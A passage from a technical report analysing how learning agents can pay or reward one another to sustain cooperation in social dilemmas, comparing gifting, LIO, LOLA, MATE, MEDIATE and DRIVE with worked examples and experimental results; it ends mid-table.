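Proof can also be genuine but misleading, for instance if an agent runs a test many times in private and shows only the best result. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) analyses a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can secretly run more and choose which results to report. The sender does worse than if it could commit to running no extra experiments, provided that the receiver is uncertain enough about how many more it can run and the sender would gain from choosing among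 them. An agent may therefore benefit from logs that it can't edit.

### When cooperation is sometimes misread

Logs and other evidence will often be imperfect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, cooperating costs the recipient 1 and is worth 2 to the payer. Suppose the payer promises t for cooperation but misreads the recipient's action with probability q, whichever action it takes. A cooperator then expects (1 − q)t and a defector expects qt. Cooperation pays only if the difference is at least 1, so

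t ≥ 1/(1 − 2q).

The table shows the smallest sufficient payment and how the two agents then divide the gain from cooperation.

| Error rate | Payment promised | Average payment to a cooperator | Payer's gain | Recipient's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.125 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 20% | 1.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 33⅓% | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

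Errors shift money to the recipient without reducing the total, as long as the payer still gains. At error rates above one third, a lone payer would lose money, so it has no reason to make the promise. A contract could make the promise worthwhile at higher error rates by charging the recipient a fixed fee in advance, but the recipient would then sometimes cooperate, pay the fee and receive nothing.

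The payer's average cost depends on the type of error. If the payer misses 30% of cooperation but never rewards a defector, it must promise 1.43. It pays this only 70% of the time, so its average cost is still 1. If it always notices cooperation but mistakes 30% of defections for cooperation, it must also promise 1.43, but it pays a cooperator every time, so its average cost is 1.43. A payer should therefore prefer a strict test, which may miss some cooperation but rarely rewards defection, provided that the recipient cares only about its average payoff and can wait for its money.

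Imperfect evidence of an agent's action can still be worth using. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) derives the exact condition under which adding an imperfect signal improves a contract that depends only on the final payoff. Roughly, the signal must provide information about the action that the payoff doesn't.

The calculation also assumes that the payer reports what it saw. If only the payer can see the signal, it can save t by falsely claiming to have seen a defection. Making the payer send t to a third party whenever it withholds the payment would remove the gain from lying, but the payments would no longer balance between the two agents. Repeated dealings offer another solution. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) considers firms that have agreed to share information about security problems but can only judge privately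 whether the others comply. It shows that sufficiently patient firms can sustain cooperation by telling each other their private assessments, even without the shared observation that standard results on repeated cooperation rely on.

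## Can agents learn to pay one another?

Most of the agents in the last three sections could predict a payment's effect before offering it. A reinforcement-learning agent starts without that knowledge and repeats whatever has earned it more reward. It will keep paying others only if it learns that doing so raises its own reward. The simplest way to test whether this happens is to add a "give reward" action and train the agents.

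### Gifts as an extra action

In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) ran this experiment in Harvest, a game in which ten agents gather apples worth a reward of 1 each. Apples regrow more slowly where few are left, and a patch that agents strip bare stays bare for the rest of the episode. Each agent can also fire a tagging beam, which removes another agent for 25 of the episode's 1,000 steps. Tagging earns no reward directly but reduces competition for the apples. Lupu and Precup added a gifting beam that splits a reward of 1 equally among all agents in range, and they compared three rules for what an agent gives up to use it.

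| Rule | What a gift costs the giver | Limit on gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 1, if anyone is in range | None |
| Fixed budget | Nothing | 40 per episode |
| Replenishable budget | Nothing | One for every two apples collected |

Under the two budget rules, an agent can't keep what it doesn't give away, so each gift adds new reward to the system. Only zero-sum gifts satisfy budget balance.

All the groups, including one without gifts, ended up with about the same harvest. But between roughly 1,500 and 3,500 episodes of training, agents without gifts and agents with gift budgets became greedy and stripped the field, and their rewards collapsed. Agents with zero-sum gifts avoided most of this collapse and reached their best performance after about 2,500 episodes, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

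Lupu and Precup attribute much of this result to tagging rather than to agents paying one another to hold back. Learning agents try actions at random, so early in training they often fired the gifting beam by accident and lost 1 if anyone was in range. They could avoid the loss by tagging whoever stood in front of them, so they became accurate with the tagging beam before they needed it. In all the groups, tagging later kept the number of active harvesters low enough for the apples to regrow.

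Gifts may also have encouraged some restraint. When Lupu and Precup took agents from different stages of training and disabled both beams, the zero-sum agents became greedy more slowly than the others while they were still giving. They still became greedy eventually, and deliberate giving died out under all three rules. A selfish agent does best by accepting gifts and making none. Agents might keep giving if they could favour those who gave in return, but in this experiment they all looked alike. Lupu and Precup chose this design because learning a separate policy towards every other agent becomes unmanageable in a large group.

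### Why gifts help in a Stag Hunt but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma

*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) proves that rational players never make zero-sum gifts in a game they play only once. Each player chooses an action and a gift at the same time, so a gift of g lowers the giver's payoff by g whatever the others do. Nobody gives anything in a pure equilibrium, and the game has the same pure equilibria as it would without gifts. Zero-sum gifts therefore can't make mutual cooperation an equilibrium of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Pledges can do this because players commit to them before play and make them depend on what the recipient does.

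If a game already has a good equilibrium, gifts can still affect whether learners find it. Wang and colleagues studied this in a Stag Hunt, where r is a negative number:

| | Column player hunts | Column player forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player hunts** | 2, 2 | r, 1 |
| **Row player forages** | 1, r | 1, 1 |

Mutual hunting and mutual foraging are both equilibria. If the other player hunts with probability p, hunting earns 2p + r(1 − p) on average and foraging earns 1. When r is −6, hunting is better only if p is above 7/8, so two learners who start by choosing at random will drift towards foraging. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. Wang and colleagues modelled learning with differential equations and calculated that gifts, especially large ones, enlarge the basin for mutual hunting.

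They then trained agents that use neural networks for Q-learning, with 1,024 random starts for each game and a gift size of 10. The table shows how often the agents ended up hunting together.

| Game | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, r = −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Two players, r = −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Two players, r = −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Three players, r = −6 | 7.8% | 12.1% |
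| Four players, r = −6 | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Two players, r = −6, ten rounds | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts help most when hunting alone carries a large penalty, but even then about four out of five runs end in foraging. When hunting alone carries little risk, gifts are slightly harmful, perhaps because the extra actions make exploration harder.

In Wang and colleagues' equations, gifts help because giving lowers the giver's own payoff. They explain the benefit instead as protection against the risk of hunting alone, but in a single round a gift can't depend on what the recipient does, so on average it adds the same amount to the payoffs from hunting and foraging. Suppose that two agents each hunt without giving 40% of the time and forage without giving 10% of the time. In the other half of rounds they give 10, and are equally likely to hunt or forage. As they learn to stop giving, they shift mostly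 towards hunting without giving, because they already do that more often than foraging without giving. With r at −6, this takes them past the 7/8 threshold. Without gifts, a pair that hunted 80% of the time would end up foraging.

This effect doesn't help in a Prisoner's Dilemma, which has no good equilibrium unless the players meet repeatedly. In *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication*, Kölle, Hager and colleagues (2026) tested gifts in the repeated game, using learners built from simulated quantum circuits. Over 15 runs, agents soon abandoned zero-sum gifts and settled on mutual defection. Gifts from a budget produced only brief periods of cooperation. The agents could see each other's previous moves but not each other's gifts, which made it hard to return a favour. The type of learner is unusual, so the result only modestly supports the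 view that gifts fail in this game.

### Why learners miss the benefit of giving

Paying for cooperation can be worthwhile when agents meet repeatedly, because the recipient learns from the payments. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* why the giver usually fails to account for this. In their example, a game called Escape Room, an agent earns 10 by leaving through a door. The door opens only if another agent pulls a lever, and the agent that moves to the lever loses 1. Without payments, neither agent has a reason to pull it.

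Suppose one agent gives the other a reward of 2 for pulling the lever. This more than makes up for what the recipient loses by pulling it, and the giver would still gain 8. But the recipient has to receive the reward many times, over many episodes, before it changes its behaviour. The giver's learning method credits an action only with rewards that arrive later in the same episode. It therefore records a loss of 2 for the gift and often no gain, because the recipient only starts pulling the lever regularly in later episodes.

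One solution is to make the giver learn more slowly. Yang and colleagues tested an agent that kept its rule for giving fixed over many episodes of the recipient's training, then judged the rule by the average reward it earned in test episodes at the end. This increased cooperation, but slowly. The method also needed a recipient that learned quickly, and it worked only with one giver and one recipient.

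Agents can have trouble learning to help one another even when they lose nothing by helping. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) placed two agents in a small grid with one key and a door for each agent. An agent earns a small reward for opening its own door, and both earn a larger one if both doors open. To earn the larger reward, the agent that uses the key first must drop it for the other. Malenfant and Richards call the dropped key a hidden gift because the other agent can't tell whether anyone has held it before. The gift isn't a payment, and the game isn't a social dilemma, because the first agent no longer needs the key.

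Malenfant and Richards trained each learning method with ten random seeds, and every method, including several designed for cooperation between agents, earned the joint reward less often than agents that acted at random. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open didn't help. Telling them which action they had just taken helped only simple policy-gradient learners, which adjust a policy directly to make well-rewarded actions more likely. These agents could then connect the joint reward with having dropped the key, though their success varied widely. The specialised methods still failed. Selfishness can't explain these failures, since both agents stood to gain from the joint reward. When agents fail to pay each other in an experiment, the cause may therefore be a weakness in their learning methods instead of a conflict of interest.

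### How Learning to Incentivize Others works

Yang and colleagues' solution is an agent called LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others), which calculates how the rewards it gives will change what the recipient learns. Each LIO agent has an ordinary policy, which chooses actions in the game, and a separate incentive function. The incentive function is a neural network that takes in the agent's observation and the other agents' actions, and outputs a reward for each of those agents. The rewards lie between zero and a fixed maximum, so LIO can reward others but can't punish them. These rewards are gifts in this report's sense because the giver promises nothing in advance. Unlike the gifts in Wang and colleagues' one-shot games, they depend on what the recipient has just done.

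At each step, agent j receives its reward from the environment, rⱼ, plus whatever the other agents give it:

Rⱼ = rⱼ + Σᵢ gᵢⱼ.

Here gᵢⱼ is the reward that agent i gives to agent j, and it depends on the parameters ηᵢ of agent i's incentive function. After an episode, agent j updates the parameters φⱼ of its policy by the policy-gradient method:

φ′ⱼ = φⱼ + α Σₜ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼₜ | oⱼₜ) Gⱼₜ.

Changing the parameters in the direction ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼₜ | oⱼₜ) makes the action taken at step t more likely, given what the agent observed. Gⱼₜ is the discounted total of Rⱼ from that step onwards, and α is the step size. The larger this total, the more strongly the update favours the action. The total includes payments from other agents, so those payments affect what the recipient learns.

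The agents then play another episode with their updated policies. Agent i uses it to adjust its incentive function so as to maximise

Jᵢ = E[Σₜ γᵗ r′ᵢₜ] − κ Σₜ γᵗ Σⱼ gᵢⱼₜ.

The first term is the reward agent i expects from the environment in the new episode, after the others have learned from its payments. It leaves out payments agent i receives, because its policy already takes them into account. The second term is the cost of the payments agent i made in the first episode, multiplied by a weight κ.

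To improve the first term, agent i uses the chain rule:

∂Jᵢ/∂ηᵢ = Σⱼ (∂φ′ⱼ/∂ηᵢ) × (∂Jᵢ/∂φ′ⱼ).

The first factor is how a change in agent i's payments would have changed agent j's update. Agent i can calculate it by differentiating the update rule above, which includes the payments in Gⱼₜ. The second factor is how a change in agent j's policy would affect agent i's reward, which agent i estimates from the new episode. Agent i multiplies the two factors for each recipient, sums the products, subtracts the gradient of the cost and changes its incentive function in the resulting direction. This connects a payment with its effect in a different episode.

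### One update in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, suppose the payer gives c when the other player cooperates and d when it defects. The recipient cooperates with probability q. Without payments it loses 1 by cooperating, so with them it gains c − d − 1. For a single round, its update is

q′ = q + α(c − d − 1).

If q = 0.5, c = 0.8, d = 0.1 and α = 0.1, the recipient still loses 0.3 by cooperating, so its probability of cooperating falls from 0.5 to 0.47.

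The payer now calculates how different payments would have affected this update. An increase of 1 in c would have raised q′ by α, or 0.1. The payer's own payoff is 2 higher when the other player cooperates, whatever the payer does, so it would have gained 0.2 from that increase and lost 0.2 from an increase of 1 in d. With a step size of 0.5, the payer raises c by 0.1 to 0.9 and lowers d by 0.1 to 0.

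In the next update, the recipient's probability of cooperating falls only slightly, to 0.46, and c rises to 1. Cooperation then stops falling, and it starts to rise once c exceeds 1. This threshold is the same payment derived for this game in the second section, but LIO reaches it without solving the game. Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation if they calculate these gradients exactly.

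Their proof ignores the cost of the payments, and so did their experiments with this game. The calculation shows why that matters. The payer pays c whenever the recipient cooperates, which happens with probability q, so raising c by 1 adds κq to its cost. LIO therefore increases the payment only if

2α > κq.

If the payer counts its payments in full (κ = 1), the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.5, so the payer reduces the payment, even though buying cooperation for just over 1 would be worth 2 to it in every round. LIO compares the full cost of the payment with the effect of a single learning step, which changes the recipient's behaviour only a little.

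### What the 2020 experiments found

Yang and colleagues tested LIO in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma (20 independent runs), Escape Room (20) and a small version of Cleanup (5). They compared it with ordinary learners, the same learners given an extra action for making gifts, and several other methods.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of LIO agents came close to the maximum total payoff. In two-player Escape Room, the best total is 9, because one agent earns 10 and the other loses 1 at the lever. With three players, two must pull the lever, so the best total is 8. LIO agents came close to both totals. Ordinary learners either stayed where they were or went straight to the locked door, and their total reward was negative. Learners with a gift action sometimes solved the game, but results varied greatly between runs. This supports Yang and colleagues' account of the credit problem, since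 these learners could pay each other but usually failed to learn how.

The Cleanup experiments used two agents on maps of 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 squares. Yang and colleagues removed the tagging beam and made both agents face the same way, so that they could clean only by going to the river. On both maps, one LIO agent learned to specialise in cleaning while the other gathered nearly all the apples and paid the cleaner. Their total reward approached that of a central learner trained to maximise the group's total. Ordinary learners also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples. LIO agents did better than both these learners and agents with the guilt-like motive that Hughes and colleagues had designed.

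Yang and colleagues tested what the harvester was paying for by pairing it, at various points in training, with three scripted agents. One cleaned successfully, another fired the cleaning beam but missed, and the third moved around the river without cleaning. At several points before 40,000 episodes, the harvester paid much more for successful cleaning than for misses. Later it began to pay for misses too. The partner it trained with had stopped missing by then, so the harvester may have forgotten the difference. A payer could then be exploited if its partner changed, unless it kept seeing enough failures to remember the difference.

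### What happens when only one agent uses LIO

Most of these results come from groups in which every agent runs LIO. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Yang and colleagues also paired a LIO agent with an ordinary policy-gradient learner. The ordinary learner ended up cooperating while the LIO agent defected, and total welfare was close to 3 instead of 4. These totals use this report's payoffs, which are 3 higher for each player than those in the paper. The result matches the earlier calculation for a lone payer.

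The experiment doesn't show who would profit if the payments were real. LIO's cost weight was zero in this game, so nothing kept it from paying more than necessary, up to the maximum of 3. If it paid just over 1, it would keep almost 2 and the other player would get just over 1. If it paid the maximum, it would keep nothing and the other player would get 3. Anyone deciding whether to adopt LIO would need to know which of these outcomes is more likely.

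An asymmetric version of Escape Room shows the opposite risk, that the recipient is underpaid. Only one agent can use the door, and only the other can pull the lever. A LIO agent at the door, paired with an ordinary learner at the lever, quickly brought the total reward close to the maximum of 9. But the ordinary learner's average reward, even with payments, was below the zero it could have earned by staying still. Yang and colleagues explain that the payments led the recipient to pull the lever, and because it explored less as training went on, it kept doing so even when the payments no longer covered its cost. LIO was not instructed to exploit its partner, but it could get what its objective rewarded without paying more.

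### Shaping others through payments or through actions

LIO is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent learns to influence other agents' learning for its own benefit. An earlier method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), does this through the agent's ordinary actions. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a LOLA agent considers how its moves will affect the other player's next learning update. For example, it may learn to defect after the other player defects, because this makes defection less rewarding for that player.

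LOLA has the advantage of needing no means of payment, but a LOLA agent must use the same actions to earn rewards and to influence the other agent, and these aims can conflict. A LIO agent, by contrast, can keep gathering apples while its payments teach another agent to clean. LOLA also depends on having actions that affect the other agent's reward. In Escape Room, the agent at the door has few ways to do this except by paying.

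LOLA estimates the effect of the other agent's next update before it happens, while LIO observes the effect afterward. When Yang and colleagues tested a version of LIO that didn't wait for the update, its results were more erratic, and it gave more reward than it needed to.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, LIO did about as well as LOLA. In Escape Room, where the experimenters also gave LOLA agents a gift action, LOLA succeeded only sometimes. In the asymmetric version, a LOLA agent paired with an ordinary learner found the cooperative solution in 2 of 20 runs. LOLA could give only a fixed amount there, which may explain part of the gap with LIO.

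Malenfant and Richards compared LOLA with their own method, "self-correction", in the task with the shared key. Self-correction changes an agent's update to account for the fact that the joint reward depends on a partner who is also learning. It uses only the agent's own policy, so the agent doesn't need to know its partner's. Over seven days of training, the two methods had similar median success rates, but LOLA was much less stable. However, self-correction assumes that an agent can separate its individual rewards from a reward shared by the group, and many social dilemmas have no shared reward.

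### How realistic are LIO's assumptions?

In its basic form, LIO needs access to the other agents' policy parameters and to how they update them. Competing companies are unlikely to provide this. Yang and colleagues therefore built a decentralised version, which estimates another agent's policy from its behaviour and simulates its learning. It solved Escape Room with two and three players, though more slowly.

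This version still requires access to the other agent's observations and rewards, and it assumes that the other agent learns by policy gradients. Yang and colleagues argue that these conditions hold wherever paying others is feasible, because a payer needs the same information to pay rationally. This seems too strong. A buyer can offer a fixed price for clean water without knowing what the cleaner observes or what its costs are, though the previous section showed that hidden costs will make some worthwhile deals fail. If the other agent doesn't learn from the payments, perhaps because its owner has stopped training it, LIO's calculation of their effect would be wrong.

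LIO also assumes that recipients can't refuse a payment. A recipient might have reason to refuse, because the payment enters its reward and changes its behaviour, as happened with the underpaid agent at the lever. Yang and colleagues suggest that a more intelligent agent might accept some payments and reject others. In the worked example, a recipient that understood the method could also hold out for a larger payment, because the payer raises c by the same amount at every step, however rarely the recipient cooperates.

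The weakest assumption is probably how LIO charges for payments. The recipient gets the full payment, but in Cleanup the payer's cost weight was 0.0001, so giving away 1 counted as a loss of only 0.0001. For the agents' learning, payments therefore create reward almost from nothing, which violates budget balance. Yang and colleagues found that the method was sensitive to this weight. If the weight was too large, payments fell to zero before recipients had time to respond, as in the calculation with κ = 1. If it was zero, agents might make payments that served no purpose.

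Two proposed remedies are adjusting the weight during training and looking ahead over several of the recipient's updates instead of one. Looking further ahead addresses the cause more directly, since it would count more of the payment's benefit. But it requires a longer calculation that relies even more on an accurate model of how the other agent learns.

### Larger groups and later methods

The largest group in the LIO experiments, five agents in a version of Escape Room where three had to pull the lever, also reached the best total. Yang and colleagues point out that each agent's work grows only in proportion to the number of agents it can pay. But when every agent pays and learns from every other, the number of relationships grows faster, from 20 with five agents to 90 with ten, and each relationship may require a model of another agent's learning.

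In larger groups, the free-rider problem also returns among the payers, because each agent can leave the paying to others. When payments cost almost nothing, as in LIO's version of Cleanup, agents have little reason to avoid paying, and with only two agents, there is no third agent to pay instead. LIO's success in small groups is therefore weak evidence about large ones, where each payer would bear real costs.

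Several later methods still calculate how others will respond but drop part of LIO's design. Zhu and colleagues' commitment method, which worked with up to ten players, uses no payments. Other researchers have returned to a central authority. *Managing multiple agents by automatically adjusting incentives* (Akatsuka, Teramoto and Courville, 2024) added a manager that sets incentives for agents in a simulated supply chain. The agents' reward rose by 23.8% and the manager's own by 20.1%. A single manager avoids the free-rider problem among payers, but the agents must accept its authority.

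In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) used LIO as a baseline in the Prisoner's Dilemma. LIO agents cooperated under the original payoffs but not under rescaled ones, a problem the next section discusses. The researchers also note that LIO needs full observability and enough time and experience to learn suitable payments. Their own method gives every agent a fixed rule for exchanging rewards, so agents don't have to learn payments. This makes payments much easier to get right, but an agent's owner then has to decide whether following the rule is worthwhile.

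## Would a selfish agent follow a built-in reward exchange?

In the methods below, the designer supplies the payment rule, every agent applies it at each training step, and the agents learn only how to play the game. An owner who could remove the rule from their own agent would want to know what the agent gains by following it.

### Thanking others with a fixed token

Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange*, introduced a rule called MATE (Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange). It has four steps:

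1. Each agent acts, receives a reward r and calculates r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is its own estimate of future reward, s is the old state and s′ is the new one. The result is zero or more if things went at least as well as the agent expected.
2. In the request phase, an agent that passes this test sends a token worth x to all its neighbours, the agents within communication range.
3. In the response phase, each neighbour adds x to its own reward and runs the same test. If it passes, it sends back x. If it fails, it sends back −x.
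4. Each agent learns from r plus the largest token it received as a request plus the lowest reply it received.

Using the lowest reply means that one dissatisfied neighbour is enough to penalise the sender, however many others are content.

The examples in this section use a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation, −3 for a lone cooperator, 0 for a lone defector and −2 for mutual defection. This is the game from the first section with 3 subtracted from every payoff. Two cooperators thank each other and accept each other's thanks, so each gains 2x. A lone defector also sends a token, but its victim is still worse off than it expected and sends back −x. Two defectors exchange nothing. With x = 1, the agents therefore learn from these payoffs:

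| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 1, 1 | −2, −1 |
| **Row player defects** | −1, −2 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better against a cooperator and no worse against a defector. In general, as Altmann and colleagues (2026) show, the token must satisfy

x ≥ max{P − S, (T − R)/3},

which is 1 in this game.

A token can also be too large, although the formula gives no upper limit. In the table, the result of each test is fixed, but in training the result depends on what the agent has come to expect. Suppose the victim expects −1 a round and gets −3. A token of 1 leaves it with −2, which is still less than it expected, so it objects. A token of 3 leaves it with 0, which is more than it expected, so it sends back 3, and the defector ends with 3 instead of a penalty.

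*Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of "bribery" in a game called Coin. Agents of different colours collect coins, each worth 1 to the agent that picks it up. If the coin has another agent's colour, that agent loses 2. With four agents, a token of 1 worked well. With tokens of 0.25, 0.5, 2 or 4, the group earned less than agents acting at random, though more than ordinary learners. Agents took one another's coins when tokens were too small, and one agent often gave the rest tokens to stay out of its way when tokens were too large. In Harvest, the apple-gathering game, tokens above 2 let most agents earn more by thanking one another for doing nothing than by picking apples.

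With a token of 1, MATE did as well as LIO in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and better in Coin, over 20 runs of each. But it needs the forward-looking test; a version that compared each reward with the agent's past average ended in mutual defection. Kölle and colleagues found that MATE produced mutual cooperation more than 87% of the time among their quantum learners, in the game where zero-sum gifts had failed.

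### Agreeing on the size of the token

In MEDIATE, agents work out the token size themselves. Altmann and colleagues (2024) first tested how using different token sizes affects cooperation between two agents in Coin. The agents cooperated most when both used 1 or both used 2, and less when one used 1 and the other used 2. MEDIATE therefore needs a way for agents to find a suitable size and agree on it.

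Each agent starts with a token of 0.1 and adjusts it after every epoch, a batch of ten episodes:

x ← max{0, x + 0.1 × (V_new − V_old)/V_old × |r_min|}.

V_old and V_new summarise the agent's value estimates in the previous and current epochs, and r_min is the lowest reward it has received from the game. If its estimates rise by 20% and its lowest reward is −2, the token grows by 0.04.

The agents then use the average of their tokens, which they calculate by additive secret sharing so that nobody has to reveal its own. Suppose three agents have tokens of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5. Each splits its token into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

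| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A's token** | 0.5 | −1.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| **B's token** | 2.0 | −0.3 | −0.7 | 1.0 |
| **C's token** | −0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| **Sum each agent announces** | 2.1 | −0.6 | 1.8 | 3.3 |

Dividing 3.3 by three gives the common token, 1.1. The announced sums reveal only the total.

Altmann and colleagues then compared methods over eight runs of each game. The two Coin columns below show the share of collected coins that matched the collector's colour. Agents that ignored colour would score about 0.50 in the two-agent game and 0.17 in the six-agent game. The Harvest column shows the group's total reward.

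| | Coin, two agents, smaller rewards | Coin, six agents | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDIATE, the better of two versions | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1,232 |
| MATE, token of 1 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 1,177 |
| LIO | 0.69 | 0.17 | 1,192 |
| Ordinary learners | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1,220 |

MEDIATE's advantage is clear in the first column, where a token of 1 was too large for the rewards. In Harvest, its lead over ordinary learners is within the margin of error. The better of the two versions varied by game.

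Secret sharing keeps each agent's token private but doesn't ensure that agents report their tokens honestly. In the example, an agent that adds 3 to its own token raises everyone's token by 1, and nobody can tell who did it. Altmann and colleagues expect MEDIATE to withstand defectors in theory but say that tests with adversaries are still needed.

### Exchanging differences in reward

DRIVE (Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange), which Altmann and colleagues (2026) designed, has no token to choose. The agents send each other information about their actual rewards:

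1. After acting, each agent runs the same forward-looking test as in MATE.
2. If it passes, it sends its latest reward, u, to its neighbours as a request.
3. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward in the current epoch minus u. The reply is negative if the neighbour has been doing worse than the sender.
4. Each agent then learns from its shaped reward:

u + (lowest reply it received) − (lowest reply it sent).

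If an agent sent or received no replies, the corresponding term is zero.

Suppose one agent repeatedly defects while the other cooperates. The defector gets a reward of 0, passes the test and sends 0 as its request. The cooperator's average is −3, so it replies with −3 − 0 = −3. The defector's shaped reward is 0 − 3 = −3, and the cooperator's is −3 + 3 = 0, so the exchange swaps their payoffs. When both cooperate or both defect, their rewards are equal and the replies are zero.

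| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | −1, −1 | 0, −3 |
| **Row player defects** | −3, 0 | −2, −2 |

Cooperation is now dominant, because −1 is better than −3 and 0 is better than −2. Altmann and colleagues prove that the same swap makes cooperation dominant in every two-player Prisoner's Dilemma.

The proof assumes that the victim's average has fallen to −3. The penalty for a first defection is much smaller. If two agents cooperate for nine rounds and one defects in the tenth, the victim's average is −1.2. The defector's shaped reward is also −1.2, only slightly worse than the −1 it would have had by cooperating. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that agents respond to sustained exploitation and not to one unlucky step.

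DRIVE also provably still works if the environment multiplies all rewards by a positive number or adds a constant to them. Both changes preserve the order of the four payoffs, so the swap has the same effect. In games over many time steps, the guarantee requires agents to rescale their returns in each epoch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. MATE has no such guarantee. If all payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma double, MATE needs a token of 2 instead of 1.

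These theorems concern incentives and do not guarantee that learning will converge on cooperation, as Altmann and colleagues emphasise. For larger groups, the proof covers agents that play a separate Prisoner's Dilemma with each neighbour and apply DRIVE pair by pair. The version in the experiments instead takes the lowest reply across all neighbours.

The rewards must also change in the same way for everyone. Suppose both agents cooperate, but one owner records every payoff at ten times its size, so its agent gets −10 instead of −1. DRIVE would then give that agent 8 and the other −19. Agents from different companies would need a common unit for the differences between their rewards to be meaningful.

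### What happened when rewards changed

Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with MATE, LIO and inequity aversion, the guilt-like motive that Hughes and colleagues had tested in Cleanup. They ran each method 20 times for 4,000 epochs in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in Coin with two and four agents, and in Harvest with twelve. With stable rewards, DRIVE and MATE were the most cooperative methods in Coin and Harvest. The researchers then changed the rewards during training in four ways:

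- They raised the rewards steadily to five times their original size.
- They shrank them to about 2% of their original size.
- They started them at ten times the original size and added another multiple every 1,000 epochs.
- They made them swing repeatedly down to almost nothing, with each peak lower than the last.

DRIVE's results hardly changed in the first three cases. In the fourth, cooperation dipped whenever the rewards nearly vanished and then recovered quickly. MATE kept its level of cooperation only in Harvest with steadily rising rewards. Elsewhere its cooperation fell, sometimes below that of ordinary learners.

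LIO stayed cooperative in Coin with four agents but became much less cooperative in the other games. Altmann and colleagues explain that the payments it learns are tied to the size of the rewards. LIO also had little chance in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the researchers capped its payments at 3. Cooperating in that game means giving up a reward of 1 at the original scale. With steadily rising rewards, this loss passed the cap halfway through training. When rewards started at ten times the original size, the loss was 10 from the outset. A cap that grew with the rewards would have been a fairer test of whether LIO can adapt.

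Inequity-averse agents did no better than ordinary learners in either version of Coin, and they failed in the Prisoner's Dilemma even with the original payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the guilt penalty was too small to prevent defection. Each agent lost reward equal to 5% of any lead over the other agent (guilt) or five times any shortfall (envy). A lone defector therefore learned from a reward of −0.15 instead of 0, still better than the −1 from cooperating, while its victim learned from −18. Cooperating with a cooperator would give the higher reward only if the guilt rate exceeded one third. Scaling the payoffs doesn't change that threshold, so we can learn little from this comparison about the effect of changing rewards.

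### Giving more to those who help

LASE (Learning to balance Altruism and Self-interest based on Empathy) uses gifts that cost the giver something. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, have each agent estimate how much every other agent has just helped it and hand over a share of its reward accordingly. The share that agent i gives to agent j is

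wᵢⱼ = [Q(j's actual action) − Q expected from j] / [(n − 1)(max Q − min Q)].

Q is agent i's estimate of its own future reward, given what every agent did. The second term averages Q over the actions j might have taken, weighted by the probability agent i assigned to each. The denominator uses the best and worst actions available to j, so that agent i can't give away more than its whole reward in total. If the result is negative, agent i gives nothing. Agent i can't see j's observations, so it trains a network to estimate them and predict j's actions from them.

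In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the formula simplifies. An agent that expected its partner to cooperate with probability p gives it a share 1 − p of its own reward if the partner cooperates and nothing if it defects. A partner that cooperates receives half the giver's reward if the giver thought cooperation 50% likely, but only a tenth if the giver thought it 90% likely, so the reward for cooperating shrinks as cooperation becomes normal.

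Suppose both agents cooperate with probability p. With the first section's payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, an agent that considers only the current round gains 2 − 3p on average by cooperating. The gain is zero when p is two thirds. This agrees with Kong and colleagues' analysis, in which LASE agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma settle on cooperating more than half the time but not always. They also report that in more complex games, LASE promoted cooperation without making rewards less equal and adapted to different kinds of partner.

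### When is an exchange of rewards a payment?

When one agent pays another, the payer has less of something its owner wants, but most of the exchanges above change only the reward an agent learns from. For example, a MATE agent that receives a token in the game Coin has no more coins than before. When DRIVE lowers a defector's reward from 0 to −3, the outcome for the defector's owner is still worth 0.

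Editing an agent's training signal can still change its behaviour, often very effectively, because the agent learns to maximise whatever reward it receives. But the owner chooses how to train the agent, and needs some other reason to want the resulting behaviour. A real transfer of money gives even an owner who dislikes the rule a reason to respond to it.

One sign of the difference is whether the budgets balance, since real payments can't create value.

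| Method | What the exchange does to total reward |
|---|---|
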